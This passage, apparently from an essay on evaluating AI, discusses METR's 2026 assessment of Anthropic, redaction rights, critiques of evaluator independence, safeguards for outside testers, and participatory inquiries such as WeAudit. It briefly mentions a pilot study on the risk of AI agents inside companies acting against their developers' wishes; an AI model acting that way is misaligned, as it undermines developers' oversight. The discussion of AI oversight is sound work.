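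Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews there. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR is funded by donations and accepts none that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, so its finances are about as independent of developers as an evaluator's can be.

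METR also had good access to Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". It included figures on training, test scores for unreleased models, and the company's forecasts.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it used this right extensively. The report begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that there had been redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

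METR has published unwelcome conclusions about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about the use of the company's models. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

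METR could reach and publish its conclusions freely, but it could not publish most of its best evidence. Readers of the November assessment have to take METR's word for much of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that this is a poor basis for policy because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgments that outsiders can't examine. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if there could be no report without them.

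Companies can give access without heavy redaction. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold details of how it trains models, but not to withhold the results of a test for demeaning text or wrong advice about benefits, because learning that a model misinforms carers wouldn't help a rival build a better one. Developers therefore need much narrower redaction rights over evaluations of harm to communities than over studies like METR's.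 They would still have a case for removing users' personal details or instructions for getting round a safeguard.

In October, three weeks before METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an ongoing arrangement with narrower redaction rights, under which a METR team would have access much like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company compares the team to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto publication and may require redactions only in categories it has defined in advance. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, gives customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't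 reveal what Anthropic removed. The main weakness is that Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category.

Some critics think the arrangement cannot work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and ties too close for real independence. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

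METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the claim that METR lacks meaningful independence. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's access is harder to answer. A bank can't remove its examiners, but a METR employee can work in Anthropic's offices on a company laptop only because Anthropic allows it. Anthropic said in its announcement that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess. METR meets the financial part of that standard more clearly than the operational part.

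### Which safeguard closes which point of control

| Safeguard | What it takes out of the developer's hands | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or public funding | Pay and rehiring, and the topic if applicants propose it | Model access |
| A third party that holds the contract | Recruitment, pay and rehiring | Model access, and the third party's own interests |
| Guaranteed publication | The decision to publish, and most confidentiality claims | The choice of topic |
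| An adviser whom the co-researchers choose | Unfair confidentiality terms and one-sided analysis | Anything the group can't negotiate |
| Legal protection for testers | Access to public models | Unreleased models and internal records |
| Community ownership of data | Reuse of diaries, prompts and scores | Records that the developer holds |

With *pooled funding*, several companies pay into one fund and somebody else decides how to spend it. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier AI companies set up a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, convening its founding members and providing the first money. No single company could then punish a group for a bad report by refusing to hire it again, but the companies could still do so together if their association ran the fund. Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as something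 its members use "where appropriate", which lets the members decide when to use them. The fund would be safer if developers had no majority on its board and its rules allowed affected groups to apply with their own questions.

The James Lind Alliance goes further by banning commercial money to protect its choice of medical research questions. Public funding could give AI research similar protection, although a government that uses a chatbot to handle benefits claims also has a reason to dislike bad results. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators like METR's team, including their funding, access and independence. Governments should welcome the proposal but set the terms of their support themselves.

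If a university or charity holds the contract, the developer pays that body, which then recruits and pays the claimants. This would stop the company from making a claimant's ability to pay rent depend on whether it approves their report. But the intermediary may have interests of its own. Haarmann and colleagues describe the case of Jesse Gelsinger, a teenager who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The university, the lead researcher and the commercial sponsor were financially connected through a company that funded the institute paying for the trial. A university that receives large gifts from an AI company is a poor choice to hold that company's evaluation contract.

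A *publication guarantee* needs to be specific. The contract could give the company 30 days to comment and to request the removal of material in a few listed categories, such as personal data. Someone other than the company would settle disputes, and the report would mark every removal. The company should never be able to remove scores. In a piece that the UK's AI Security Institute summarises, the Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would let evaluators withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as ways around its safeguards.

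Claimants may sign away their independence from the developer without noticing, so they need their own adviser. A lawyer could point out that a ban on "disparaging" the developer would cover their main finding. A statistician could tell them if the developer's proposed sample is too small to detect bad advice. The measurement specialist can't fill this role if the developer employs her, however fair she tries to be. The budget should include the adviser's fee from the start, because otherwise the group would have to ask the developer for money to dispute the developer's own proposals.

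Legal protection matters most to people who test a model without permission. A company's terms of use can forbid some kinds of testing, and the company can close a tester's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Such a promise would be most useful to people who can't afford a lawyer, but a company can withdraw it if it's voluntary, so a law would be better.

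*Community ownership of data* has a precedent in the OCAP principles (ownership, control, access and possession), which First Nations in Canada apply to information about their communities. In the benefits example, the claimants would own their diaries and prompts and license them to the company for this evaluation alone. They could keep some prompts secret, which would make it harder for the company to train a model to pass the test.

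Published standards can save small groups from having to negotiate all these terms themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators that includes METR, has published a standard called AEF-1 with minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United States, the European Union and Kenya, issued a best-practice document that describes third-party evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of AI. A group of claimants could reasonably ask a developer for the terms that professional evaluators expect, and publish any refusal.

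The drug trials suggest that the choice of research question is a large source of bias that ordinary checks miss, and most of these safeguards don't address it. The remedy is to let the group choose which harm to measure, or at least add one of its own. If a developer will agree to only one other safeguard, the group should probably insist on guaranteed publication, because it can then describe every other restriction in the report.

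### Inquiries that begin without a developer

Affected people can also avoid the problem by starting their own inquiries. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, people who label data and moderate content for AI systems investigate their own workplaces. They choose their questions and publish the results in forms such as essays, films and comics. This is closer to Heron and Reason's method than most of the AI workshops are, since the workers study their own experience. But they study the work behind AI systems and do not score the systems' outputs, so their inquiry is not a model evaluation. Even if their inquiry is independent of a developer, workers may put their jobs at risk by publishing what they know about an employer.

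*Participatory AI Research Network* (Coalition for Independent Technology Research, 2026) describes several other projects that gather evidence about a company from the people who deal with it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used a browser plug-in called Turkopticon to rate clients so they could avoid bad ones. Over time, the ratings also became useful evidence about Amazon's platform. The Workers' Algorithmic Observatory collects data from drivers and couriers to find out how companies such as Uber and DoorDash set pay and schedules. Its records cover a long period, so they can show changes that a snapshot would miss.

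These workers could not see inside the companies' systems, so they pooled information about what the systems had done to each of them. Claimants could do the same by saving their conversations with a chatbot in a shared archive. The archive would show what claimants asked and what advice they got, which is often better evidence than answers to invented prompts. It would not be a random sample, though, because people who got bad advice might be more likely to contribute.

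The Participatory AI Research Network is a support group for people who run such projects. It began after more than a hundred people responded to Matias and Price's paper on public involvement in the science of AI, and it now meets monthly. Its members admire projects such as MindBench, which evaluates how language models deal with mental health. People with a history of mental illness can volunteer as MindBench raters or take a larger part in shaping the project's direction. Membership in the network doesn't provide money or access to a model, but an inexperienced group could find the independent adviser it needs there.

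In Austin, Texas, the nonprofit Measure worked with the city and a local AI alliance to involve about 409 residents in five meetings on how to oversee AI. Styles, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogative Reasoning and the Problem with the "Human in the Loop"*, write that the published briefs directly informed recommendations for city policy. They do not name a policy that changed, and Styles founded Measure, so the claim is the organisers' view of their own success. Measure is now running a pilot with thirteen community organisations, which use a generative AI tool to plan projects and check its output at every step for stereotyping, erasure and invented facts. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, pays for the pilot. The repeated checking resembles the cycles that the other AI projects lacked, but the results are not yet complete.

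These groups give up access. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. With *black-box* access, an auditor can ask a system questions and read its answers. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers set during training). *Outside-the-box* access includes code, training data and the developer's own test results.

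An independent group usually has only black-box access to a commercial model, which is enough to measure many harms. The claimants could put thousands of questions to X and count the bad answers, but they could not find out how many real users had followed the advice, whether the company already knew about the problem, or whether the next version would be better. They might also have trouble repeating their test if the company changed the model without notice. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to a model's weights.

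Models with public weights avoid some of these difficulties. In *WeAudit*, a university-led study, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 people spend three weeks looking for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model. Nobody needed the developer's permission. The researchers then showed the results to ten industry practitioners working on generative AI, who found them insightful and could imagine using the method in their own companies. Their response suggests that the reports were good, but it does not show that their companies would act on the findings.

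The claimants could get independence and access from separate projects. In the first, they could use a foundation's money to define the harm, write the rubric and test the public version of X, then publish everything except a reserve of secret prompts. They could then ask the company for its internal records and an early look at the next model. The company might refuse or attach conditions, but the claimants could turn down bad terms without losing the definition, rubric and first scores, which would already be public.
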